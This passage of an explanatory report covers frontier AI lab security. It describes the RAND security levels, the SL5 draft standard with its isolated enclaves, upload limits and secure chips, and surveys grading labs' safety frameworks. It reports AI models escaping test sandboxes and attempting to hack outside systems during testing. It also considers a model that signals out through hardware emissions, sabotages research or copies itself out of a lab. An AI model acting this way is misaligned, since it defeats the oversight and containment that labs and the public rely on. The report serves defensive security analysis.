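This was a small-scale common-cause failure. Three rival labs relied on one company, and its error exposed models from all three to outsiders. The Next Web (2026) calls it "a single point of failure" in the testing of frontier models.

Anthropic's earliest incidents date to April, but it did not disclose them until the end of July. Neither Irregular nor its clients appear to have noticed the problem for about three months. A lab could reduce this risk by checking for itself that a contractor's test environment is sealed before connecting a model with its safeguards switched off.

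The contractor's mistake was only part of the cause. Anthropic's own review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), concluded that its models had dismissed evidence that the systems around them were real, but found no attempt at concealment. Better test environments would limit the damage when models dismiss such evidence, but would not stop them from doing so.

Britain's AISI reported a different kind of case in August, documenting 19 actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, which OpenAI says was to make the tests more realistic. ComplexDiscovery reports that the models' attempts on outside systems failed and that none of the models escaped. Counting these actions with the successful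 break-ins would exaggerate how often isolation fails, but they are still evidence about how the models behave.

### Why the public record is incomplete

Labs decide much of what the public learns about their failures. OpenAI did not announce the 2023 intrusion, and the Ding case became public because prosecutors brought charges. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in before OpenAI said anything. California's law on frontier AI did not require OpenAI to report the incident, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

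Labs also choose how much to disclose and when. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated" and did not mention the warnings in May and June. Two days later, its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident, according to Fortune (2026). The full report five weeks later was far more candid. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general has sent OpenAI a subpoena and that other states have asked it to preserve documents, so officials may be able to check its account against internal records.

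Labs announced a series of testing incidents between July and September 2026, but some had happened months earlier. The attention to Hugging Face probably led other companies to search their old records, so the cluster of announcements may reflect more searching as well as more incidents.

Comparisons between labs are also unreliable. Anthropic and OpenAI have many published incidents partly because they or outside observers looked for problems and reported them. A lab with no published incidents may have better security, or it may have looked less carefully or disclosed less. Disclosure can also serve a company's interests. By calling the Hugging Face incident "unprecedented" and saying it involved "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", OpenAI admitted a failure while advertising a powerful model.

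Finally, some failures leave much more evidence than others. Labs record what their models do during tests, often including their written reasoning, so investigators can reconstruct an incident weeks later. A spy who reads researchers' messages may leave only a few ordinary-looking logins, and an employee who memorises a technique may leave nothing. Incidents caused by models therefore probably make up a larger share of the publicly known security failures at frontier labs than of all such failures.

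## Security levels proposed for AI labs

To protect its models, a lab has to decide which attackers to stop, because stopping a state costs far more than stopping a criminal gang. The usual scale for this comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which offers it as a rough guide for labs rather than a complete standard. The scale covers only the theft or copying of weights, not sabotage, misuse by paying customers, or the theft of code or training data.

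### How thieves could take the weights

RAND lists 38 methods of theft, which it calls attack vectors, in nine categories. The researchers included a vector if they found evidence that attackers had used it against real systems, if most of the experts who commented thought it a likely future threat, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public.

| Category | Vectors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
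| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using a flaw that a lab has not yet patched, or one that nobody has reported |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking staff, cracking passwords |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Breaking its encryption, stealing a secret on which it relies |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finding a faulty setting or a less secure copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Tampering with machine-learning software, training an imitation on the model's answers |
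| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Reading a computer's radio emissions, reaching a network with no outside connection |
| Physical access | 7 | Planting a device, breaking in with weapons |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromising equipment or code that the lab uses |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion, placing a job candidate |

Recent incidents fit these categories. The Microsoft signing key that intruders used in 2023 was a secret that an access control system relied on, and the tampered versions of LiteLLM were a supply chain attack.

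Each category can give a thief a route to the weights, so strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. A lab with excellent software defences can still have its model stolen if an engineer leaves a second copy on a poorly guarded server. Citing press reports about Meta and Mistral, RAND counts one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Both companies had already given the models to selected outsiders, so the leaks did not require a break-in.

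### Five classes of attacker and five levels

RAND classifies operations rather than the organisations behind them, because the same government may make a routine attempt on one target and a top-priority attempt on another. Each security level is designed to counter one class of operation and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Operations it should stop | Sample measures |
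|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Attacks by amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | A second proof at login, an access log, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Moderate or untargeted efforts by professionals | Storing weights only on servers, tracking every copy, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Attacks by criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that makes weights hard to copy, approval by several people, a programme against insider threats |
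| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, a ban on devices near the weights, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, personal protection for key staff |

To assign defences to security levels, the researchers asked experts how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each attack vector against an average technology company with SL1 defences. They converted the answers into scores from 1 to 5. A defence against a vector belongs at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for that vector. Eight vectors scored 1 for the three weaker classes but higher for states, so a lab that has planned only for criminals may have no defence against those vectors.

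SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of precautions that any careful company takes. At SL3, a lab has to assume that an attacker already has inside access or knows of a secret flaw, so it gives fewer people and programs access to the weights. At SL4, it builds its most important protections into hardware instead of relying on software or general-purpose machines for them.

RAND also asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer stopped nine attacks in ten and the layers failed independently, two layers would let through one attack in 100 and four would let through one in 10,000. But two layers that rely on the same identity service can fail together.

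Even SL4, a high security level, leaves considerable risk. By definition, an SL4 system can "likely" stop a routine state operation, but the leading states can each run more than 100 of these a year. A defence that stops nine in ten attempts has slightly less than an even chance of stopping all of seven attempts.

The levels are based on expert judgement, and nobody has tested them against real attackers of each class. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. Some also insisted that a lab must limit access to the weights to the low tens of people, which others considered unnecessary or impractical. The public record cannot settle these disputes, because many of the national security experts said most of the top-level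 state attacks they knew of had never become public.

In 2024, RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that security reviews put both labs at or just below SL3, though Anthropic disputes the reviews.

### Why ideas are harder to guard than weights

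Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to algorithmic insights, drawing on a 2025 workshop and interviews with 20 experts. They identified 44 attack vectors and defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five classes of attacker. These levels supplement weight security rather than replace it, because stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques used to create them.

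A lab can keep its model's weights on a few guarded servers, and most people who use the model never need direct access to them. But a research idea is usually in code, documents and people's memories at once, and each needs a different defence. Engineers also have to know a technique to apply it. Outsiders can work out some ideas from the product alone, such as training a model to reason at length before it answers.

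More money and equipment do not necessarily help. The experts thought every class of attacker, including amateurs, could easily exploit human weaknesses such as careless talk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to protect.

The main proposed remedy is compartmentalisation, meaning each person learns only what their work requires. ISL1 and ISL2 add little to normal good practice. ISL3 introduces formal labels for sensitive information and divides the network into segments. At ISL4 and ISL5, staff work in shielded rooms, undergo vetting to government standards and accept limits on their travel and communication. These measures are likely to disrupt research more than guarding weights does, because they restrict everyday conversation between colleagues. A lab might therefore reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and only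 ISL2 for its ideas.

Some ideas are not worth this effort because they may give a lab an advantage for only a few weeks before someone else discovers them, while others stay valuable for years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave labs to decide which ideas to protect and do not estimate what the theft of any particular idea would cost.

### The draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that began in March 2025, is trying to turn the highest level into detailed requirements. Its participants include decision-makers at AI labs, chip suppliers and data centre operators, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page by its host organisation, the Institute for Security and Technology. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March 2026. This version, 0.1, still appears to be the latest.

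The draft's acknowledgements list OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA as contributors, though contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it. Their involvement makes it more likely that labs could accept the requirements, but it also means that people from the labs are helping to write a standard that others may use to judge those labs.

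The assumed attacker is an operation comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. They can spend years and up to $1 billion on the task, using infrastructure and access that a state has built over decades. They may hack the lab, recruit its staff, tamper with its deliveries or enter its buildings.

Thiergart and colleagues' design is for a lab that has almost fully automated its AI research. They expect such a lab to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. The design depends on this assumption because a public service needs an internet connection, and RAND did not think that standard products and practices could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. The draft therefore covers only development, training and internal use. A lab that also wanted to sell the model to the public would have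 to run it outside the protected network or find another solution.

### The cut-off network and its enclaves

The SL5 network has no connection to the outside world, but it can link several protected sites, such as a data centre and an office in San Francisco, through encrypted connections. Each connection passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one company's product does not expose the traffic.

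Weight enclaves are more tightly isolated areas inside this network. They contain the protected models and the machines that need to read the weights. A researcher who wants to try a new way of adjusting a model would work as follows:

1. The researcher writes the program in the wider SL5 network, because the rules forbid interactive coding inside an enclave.
2. The lab tests the program and signs it cryptographically.
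3. The enclave's machines check the signature and refuse to run anything without one.
4. The results leave the enclave through a connection that can carry only a limited amount of data.

The rules are looser in the wider network. Research experiments that a model designs and runs itself take place there, in confined environments, so quickly written code does not access the weights.

Incoming data can also be dangerous. An attacker could plant text in a training dataset to give the model a hidden weakness. New data stays in a physically separate staging area while software screens it and people review what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues admit that even the best available screening is not good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

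### How much a data limit helps

Special hardware caps the speed at which data can leave an enclave. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* explains that, because weights are so much larger than most secrets, a limit could leave enough room for a model's answers but too little to steal the model. This might work even if the attacker had completely taken over the servers. Anthropic has already adopted upload limits, according to Rinberg, a researcher who has studied them with colleagues.

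The time a thief needs is the size of the weights divided by the speed limit. Stealing two terabytes of weights would take about 23 days at one megabyte a second, or a little over six years at ten kilobytes a second.

Almost any model would be obsolete after six years. Twenty-three days gives defenders some time to notice the theft, but perhaps not enough, since the intruders at Microsoft in 2023 went unnoticed for longer. The draft asks each lab to choose its own limit, based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects.

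These times are for a thief who sends the weights at full size. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could shrink the weights 16 to 100 times with little loss, which would cut six years to between three weeks and five months. A lab should therefore base its limit on the smallest copy that would still be useful to a thief.

The limit of ten kilobytes a second, or roughly 1,700 English words a second, leaves plenty of room for internal research. A lab can save capacity by removing a model's written reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave. A popular public service would need far more capacity. Sending 1,000 words a day to each of 100 million people would take about 600 gigabytes a day, and a connection with that capacity could carry two terabytes in just over three days. A thief who used all of it would cut off every customer and alert the lab at once, while a thief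 who used 1% would need about 11 months.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some said they were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to that work. Both sides may be right about different cases, because a strict limit suits a research network much better than a mass-market chatbot.

A limit on outgoing data does almost nothing to protect ideas. At ten kilobytes a second, a 500-word description of a new training method could be sent out in about a third of a second. The limit also cannot stop a researcher from remembering the method, an intruder from sabotaging the model, or a thief from collecting its answers to train an imitation. Large transfers between enclaves require encrypted disks, which bypass the limit and need their own physical protection.

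### Chips that hide weights from their host

Models run on specialised AI chips inside a server, known as the host. An attacker who controls the host can often read what is in the chips' memory. The draft requires chips that prevent this themselves:

1. Before it receives any weights, the chip proves its identity and shows that it is running approved firmware, its built-in software.
2. The weights arrive in encrypted form.
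3. The chip blocks the host from the relevant memory and only then decrypts them.
4. It encrypts the results before it gives the host access again.

The chips also have to encrypt everything they send to one another and resist physical tampering, because the weights must be readable inside a chip while it is calculating.

An Anthropic paper describes two approaches to protecting models while they are in use. One builds the protection into the AI chip, and the other extends a protected area of the host's main processor to cover the chip. The draft requires the first approach, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend partly on the host's processor, and commercial chip makers do not promise protection against physical attack. Current products also cannot stop an attacker from combining several harmless operations into one that leaks data.

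The building must prevent signals from leaking as well as keep intruders out. Protected areas have no wireless devices and, wherever safety rules allow, no windows. People enter through two interlocking doors so that nobody can slip in behind a colleague. The racks that hold protected models need 100 decibels of shielding, which cuts the power of radio emissions by a factor of ten billion. The shielding is mainly meant to prevent eavesdropping, but Thiergart and colleagues also consider that an advanced model might deliberately vary its hardware's emissions to send a message.

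### Staff, two-person rules and suppliers

The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, from people with ordinary company access to custodians of the model weights. Everyone completes a background form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. For the top two levels, the lab also interviews the candidate and referees. It repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Staff at the third level and above must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and those at the fourth level and above must also give notice of travel.

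Only custodians may enter the protected areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Two people, including at least one custodian, must also approve critical operations on the weights. A lab can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can use it alone.

The value of a two-person rule depends on how many people have access. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of working for a foreign state, independently of the others.

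| People with access | Chance that at least one is a spy | Chance that at least two are |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 200 | 87% | 60% |

The rule cuts the risk roughly tenfold when 20 people have access. With 200, there are more likely than not to be at least two spies, though they would still have to be on duty together. This supports the experts who wanted to reduce access to the low tens of people. The calculation is optimistic in one respect, because a state that has recruited one employee can use that person to approach a second.

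Suppliers face similar checks. The lab keeps a list of them, ranks them by importance and assesses them continuously. Its contracts must hold the suppliers' subcontractors to the same rules. Before accepting a delivery of AI chips, the lab tests a sample to confirm that the security features work, and it may X-ray critical parts to look for tampering. The draft also calls for more than one source of critical parts where possible, but a second supplier does not always exist.

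### Why the work starts years ahead

Version 0.1 covers only the requirements that take longest to meet. A lab cannot add a memory lock to a finished chip, for example, so it has to agree on such features with the manufacturer before the design goes to the factory. Shielded buildings and a thorough vetting system also take years to set up. SL5 needs many ordinary controls too, which the draft leaves to later versions.

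The aim is to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and to let a lab activate it within six months of deciding to. Thiergart (2025), speaking to other specialists in *Security*, described this as giving American labs the option of SL5 within three years. The decision about whether a future model needs SL5 can wait, but someone has to pay for the slow parts of the preparation before the answer is known.

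Early preparation could greatly reduce how much AI cyber capabilities grow while a lab is reaching SL5. Suppose a lab discovers that its model needs SL5 and takes three years to get there from nothing. If the cyber time horizon kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow about 200-fold in that time. If the slow parts were already in place, activation would take six months, and the time horizon would grow about 2.4-fold. To be ready on time, the lab would still have to decide to activate SL5 six months before the model became dangerous.

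The target date may be too late. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation that it will have automated AI researchers by 2028. They also cite a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successor. If Amodei is right, the situation they designed SL5 for could arrive in 2027, before any lab can activate SL5.

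*Securing AI from exfiltration* reports that the task force is building prototypes and that another group, Intelligence Security Lab, is developing highly secure computing clusters.

### Whether SL5 is worth the cost

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who co-wrote the 2024 study of weight security, says full-scale SL5 facilities would need tens of billions of dollars. He proposes that the US government own them and run them with companies, starting with small pilot sites that run models but do not train them from scratch. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) also warns that stronger security could cost the companies dearly.

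Nevo's figure looks smaller beside Anthropic's cloud commitments of at least $475 billion. It also does not separate the cost of security from the cost of the data centre itself, much of which a lab would have to pay anyway. Who should pay is a harder question. Nevo uses the externality argument to justify public support. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) likewise treats lab security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision.

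Slower research may be a bigger obstacle than money. Suppose a lab is six months ahead of its rivals and SL5 slows its research by 20%. Over a year, it loses 2.4 months of its lead. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead, a lab that cared only about staying ahead would not activate SL5 unless this cut the year's risk of theft by more than 40 percentage points. This calculation leaves out the harm that a stolen model could do to everyone else.

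Nevo replies that developing the tools for SL5 does not alone slow AI progress. This is a good answer to people who oppose preparing for SL5, but a lab would still have to decide later whether to activate it, probably in the middle of a race, when slowing down would hurt it most. The draft limits the slowdown by allowing fast experiments outside the enclaves, though nobody yet knows how much research would still slow down.

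Training a model across several sites could become impractical, because each enclave has to fit inside one facility and no network may connect two enclaves directly. A courier who drove two terabytes of disks to another site in four hours would move data about 140 times as fast as a limit of one megabyte per second allows. But chips that train a model together normally exchange updates continuously, and a courier can deliver them only a few times a day. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some kinds of training might manage with one exchange a day, but they call this speculative. A lab could avoid the problem by building one very large site, if it could find enough power and land.

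### Whether SL5 could stop a state

Private vetting is one of the weakest parts of the design. A company can use only information it can lawfully obtain, which excludes most of what intelligence agencies know. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that labs have begun to recruit from those agencies. These recruits know how spies work, but they cannot bring their former agencies' files. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that labs may need classified contracts, arrangements to share information with the government, or a new law. Nevo cites US rules for the nuclear industry as a precedent for special vetting. Until something similar exists for AI, labs will have to rely on two-person rules and tight limits on access to guard against spies whom background checks miss.

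Some experts think that no defence can stop a determined state. There is some historical support for this view, as RAND lists US intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme among the well-defended targets that have suffered severe breaches. A physical gap between networks does not guarantee safety either, since crossing one is among the 38 attack vectors.

But for SL5, RAND asks only for a credible case that the system would stop most top-priority attempts by leading states. Delaying a theft is also valuable, because a stolen model loses much of its worth as newer ones appear. If SL5 forced a state to spend two years on a theft that now takes a month, the state would get an old model. The attempt would also use up one of the few top-priority operations that even the strongest states can run. SL5 is therefore a reasonable goal for making theft slower, rarer and harder, but it would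 be a mistake for a lab to treat it as a guarantee.

Testing could show how close a system comes to this goal. Nevo proposes that the NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command attack important AI systems every three months, using secret software flaws, physical intrusion and the passwords of real employees. A successful attack would expose a weakness that the lab could fix. Failed attacks would not prove the system is safe, because a foreign state may know methods that American agencies do not.

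### What the draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues put three questions first: whether private vetting can ever be enough, whether anyone can reliably detect hostile content in incoming data, and whether long-distance links can withstand a state. If the answer to the third is no, SL5 may rule out training across several sites. They also list more specific questions, including these:

- Will chips with the required security features be available in time?
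- How low should the data limit be?
- Is commercial encryption strong enough, or do labs need equipment certified by the NSA?
- How much shielding do the racks need, and can separate sites safely share power and cooling systems?
- How should a lab vet staff who are not US citizens?
- How closely can it monitor employees in California and Illinois, which have strict privacy laws?

The draft also does not yet include specific measures against a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the lab. Many defences against spies, such as the data limit and the ban on unsigned code, would also help against such a model. But a model that does most of a lab's research would need wide access to be useful, and the lab could not simply dismiss it as it would a suspect employee.

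It is also unclear who should decide whether a building is secure enough. Government agencies approve their own secure facilities under an official system, but the draft lets a lab's chief security officer or site security manager certify the lab's buildings. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this provides any meaningful assurance. A security officer who refused to certify a new data centre could delay the employer's most important project.

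## Surveys and audits: how ready the labs are

Incidents show where a lab's defences failed, but not how strong its other defences are. Few independent testers have examined a lab's security and published the results, so outsiders judge those other defences mainly from expert opinion, published policies and the labs' own accounts.

### What experts would do first

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked specialists which projects would do most for AI security. The researchers, most of them from RAND and Irregular, consulted more than 20 people in stages:

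1. They interviewed five experts, out of 30 they had invited, and listed 60 possible projects.
2. At a workshop, 14 participants added ideas and rated the importance of each project from 1 to 5. Seven came from industry, four from government and three from civil society.
3. Seven more experts estimated how much effort each project would take.
4. The researchers counted the existing efforts on each project. To score cost-effectiveness, they divided importance by the effort required, then divided again by the number of existing efforts plus one.

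| Rank | Most important | Most cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage | A public hub of security guidance |
| 2 | Sharing of threat intelligence and incident reports | Specifications for top-tier staged attacks |
| 3 | Rules for what AI agents may access | Plans for responding to incidents |
| 4 | Chips that protect models while they run | A risk management framework for AI agents |
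| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | Study of how AI might attack its own host |

Under a deterrence strategy, the US government would tell other states in advance how it would respond to an attack on a lab, for example with sanctions if they stole model weights. This strategy ranked first with 46.89 points, just ahead of sharing government intelligence with labs, at 46.75.

That order depends on how the researchers converted the ratings. They counted a 5 as 100 points, a 4 as 10 and a 3 as 1, so a few 5s could raise a project's score a lot. The published averages imply that only nine people rated the deterrence strategy and that four of them gave it a 5. On the original scale it averages 4.0, compared with about 4.3 for intelligence sharing. The experts thought both were important, but we can't tell from the survey which matters more.

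Cheap projects that few people have started tend to rank higher on the cost-effectiveness list. The guidance hub came first even though its importance score was only 8.75. Protective chips came fourth for importance but scored just 0.02 for cost-effectiveness. The formula counts every existing effort as an equal contribution, so it may undervalue a hard problem that many teams are working on and none has solved.

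Gekker and colleagues disclose a substantial commercial interest. Two of them co-founded and own shares in Irregular, which sells staged attacks, security assessments and audits. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author co-founded a company that sells tools for monitoring AI agents. RAND therefore had independent reviewers examine the paper. The reviewers had no financial stake in the organisations affected, read the full disclosure first, and considered whether the method or the recommendations favoured the authors with conflicts of interest.

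This is a serious safeguard, and the workshop participants, not the researchers, rated importance. But protocols for auditing labs had the second-highest cost-effectiveness score and specifications for staged attacks the third, and Irregular sells both services. (The published cost-effectiveness list omits the audit protocols, which appear on the importance list instead.) The cost-effectiveness scores also relied more on the researchers' judgement than the importance ratings did, because the researchers decided which existing efforts to count. Reviewers could check that work but could not change who had attended the workshop.

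Gekker and colleagues cite a 2025 World Economic Forum report as evidence of a widening gap. In that report, 66% of organisations expected AI to affect cybersecurity significantly within a year, but only 37% had a process for checking the security of AI tools before using them. These figures describe organisations in general at one point in time, so they cannot show that the gap is widening or how well frontier labs protect themselves.

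### Grades for the labs' safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the written safety frameworks of 12 companies. The team worked at SaferAI, which studies how AI companies manage risk. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% for exemplary treatment. Firm commitments scored higher than promises to "consider" something.

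Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Low scores are unsurprising because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. But a hypothetical company that copied the best provision any of the 12 had written for each criterion would score 54%, so a lab at the median could triple its score just by making commitments that other labs have already made.

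The grades for security measures differ greatly from the overall scores.

| Company | Whole framework | Security measures |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 18% | 74% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 49% |
| Anthropic | 34% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 40% |
| Meta | 21% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% |

Amazon leads because it spends nearly three pages on its security, including the encryption standards it uses. xAI gets nothing because it says it has "appropriate" standards without describing them.

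A separate criterion was whether a company states how secure a model with given capabilities must be. Meta scored 75% for its goals, despite naming few measures to reach them. OpenAI scored only 10%, because it describes measures but not how much protection would be enough. The Emirati company G42 scored highest, at 90%, but the researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped write its framework.

Few companies offered evidence that their measures would work. Amazon scored highest, at 50%, for using mathematical methods to verify some of its protections. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described any substantial outside check on whether their security was sufficient, and each scored 25%.

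Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they graded documents, not practice. A lab may do more or less than it publishes. xAI, for example, had promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without the usual report containing them. The grades also don't measure whether a detailed promise is a good one. Anthropic's grade applies to version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

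### What the policies have in common

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the same 12 companies' policies without grading them. Every policy except Naver's covers the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds that call for new safeguards, and eight give conditions for halting development.

METR counts xAI among the 11, even though SaferAI gave xAI's security measures 0%. The two findings are compatible because METR recorded whether a policy addressed the subject, while SaferAI looked for details. The agreement METR found is therefore shallower than one might infer from "11 of 12".

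The extracts in METR's comparison also show that many policies are more specific about criminals than about states. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic aimed to protect weights from criminal groups, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. Microsoft promises to protect models in its "high" risk class against most cybercrime groups and insiders. For its "critical" class, it says only what the requirements "will likely include", such as physical limits on outgoing data. G42's written policy is more ambitious, since its top levels should resist thieves with state support.

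### Google DeepMind's levels and the whole-field condition

Google DeepMind ties its recommendations to RAND's security levels. METR lists those in version 3.0 of its framework:

| Model capability | Recommended level |
|---|---|
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | SL2 |
| Help with cyberattacks | SL2 |
| Harmful manipulation of people | SL2 |
| Speeding up AI research | SL3 |
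| Automating AI research | SL4, if the whole field adopts it |

Models that can do AI research get the strictest levels because a thief could use them to build still more powerful models. SL2 now looks too low for a model with strong hacking skills. By RAND's definition, it does not protect against a determined criminal syndicate, which could use such a model to take over companies' networks. Google DeepMind chose SL2 before any model had taken over a network in Britain's tests.

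There is a good argument for the whole-field condition. A lab that acts alone pays the full cost of SL4 but gives the world little extra protection. Suppose five labs have equally useful models, and each has a 20% chance of losing its weights to a state in a given year. The chance that at least one model is stolen is 67%. If one lab cuts its own risk to 1%, that chance falls only to 59%, because a thief can still target the other four. If all five labs cut their risk to 1%, it falls to 5%.

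The argument is much weaker for a lab with a clear lead, since a thief could not get an equivalent model elsewhere. It also gives every lab a reason to wait for the others. A recommendation that applies only when everyone follows it gives no guidance to a lab whose model can automate AI research next month and whose rivals have done nothing.

Anthropic has moved in the same direction. Its current policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. The blogger Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that these recommendations include SL4, and objects that the company's own plans are now "public goals" instead of commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that some safeguards the company once envisaged, such as strong protection against misuse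 by states, would probably be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve. The new policy is more honest than a promise the company could not keep, but it leaves nobody responsible for reaching SL4.

### Estimates of where labs stand

In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 or becoming established at SL3, while a few might have begun on SL4 and some were much lower. Thiergart stressed that this was a personal estimate, since labs do not publish their levels. As co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, Thiergart had unusually good contacts at the labs, but also a reason to emphasize how far they were from SL5.

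About a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier labs at roughly SL3. Anthropic already has some protections that resemble SL4 measures, according to the essay, but a few such measures do not put a lab at SL4. Anthropic's computers run only approved programs, and it limits how fast data can leave, though in the network rather than in the dedicated hardware SL4 requires.

The 2026 security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic also placed both labs at or just below SL3, which Anthropic disputes. Three similar estimates are more convincing than one, but they are probably not independent, because people in this small field read the same documents and talk to the same staff. The estimates also can't be used to measure how much labs improved between 2025 and 2026, because different people made them using different and mostly unpublished methods.

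### What Anthropic reports about itself

Anthropic has published unusually detailed accounts of its own security. In May 2025, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) announced stronger protection for the company's model weights and stronger safeguards against misuse. Anthropic began publishing broader risk reports in February 2026, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) sets dated goals and records whether the company has met them.

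The roadmap makes a weaker claim than meeting a specific security level. Anthropic hopes and expects to remain "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but says it cannot assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. This caution is reasonable because protection that works today may not work against next year's methods.

The largest security goal in Anthropic's roadmap is to complete a strong majority of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. Anthropic considers it plausible that its models could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but this one is not among those it lists for that point. Google DeepMind recommends SL4 for models that can fully automate AI research. Outsiders cannot fully check Anthropic's progress because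 it has removed parts of the roadmap from the public version to avoid helping attackers.

Another project tested how Anthropic's researchers might work under extreme security, including on isolated networks. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that the company moved the deadline for the first phase from May to September because it had prioritized other security work. In May, the company also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It judged the goal "broadly achieved", although it had done little on the physical protections in the original plan. The result is still useful evidence for the debate over SL5, because estimates of how much isolation slows research have had little practical testing.

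Anthropic's August 2026 risk report contains some of the strongest evidence that a safeguard in a lab's policy may not be operating in practice. Anthropic introduced filters in May 2025 to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run until April 2026 on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate its models. About 50,000 people had access through those platforms.

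In the same report, Anthropic acknowledges a gap in internal monitoring. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, the company's later review of activity records still does not cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computing clusters. Under the roadmap, Anthropic aims to bring all critical AI development into central records by January 2027.

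These admissions work against Anthropic's interests, which makes them more credible than its favourable claims.

### How little outsiders have checked

Outside reviews so far cover only small parts of the labs' readiness. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined one section of Anthropic's February risk report. METR did not object to how Anthropic presented the evidence, but thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. The review did not cover Mythos Preview, and it was not a security audit.

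After its models entered outside systems, Anthropic announced a further independent review with METR in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Such reviews depend on what a lab agrees to share. In a follow-up letter, US Rep. Casar's office (2026) listed questions that Anthropic had not fully answered. Anthropic had searched 141,006 test runs for similar incidents, but the office asked which models and dates these covered and whether the company could confirm that it had found every case.

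A good audit would have to test a lab's defences as well as review its policies. It would also need auditors who do not depend on the lab for future work. Such auditors are hard to find because the same few companies test models, advise on standards and sell security assessments.

### Where opinion and the incident record part ways

The two kinds of evidence show several of the same weaknesses. Experts ranked incident sharing near the top of their priorities, and OpenAI's slow response to the Hugging Face break-in showed why it matters. They also wanted rules for what AI agents may access and more study of AI as an attacker. Both needs became more pressing when models from four companies entered outside systems.

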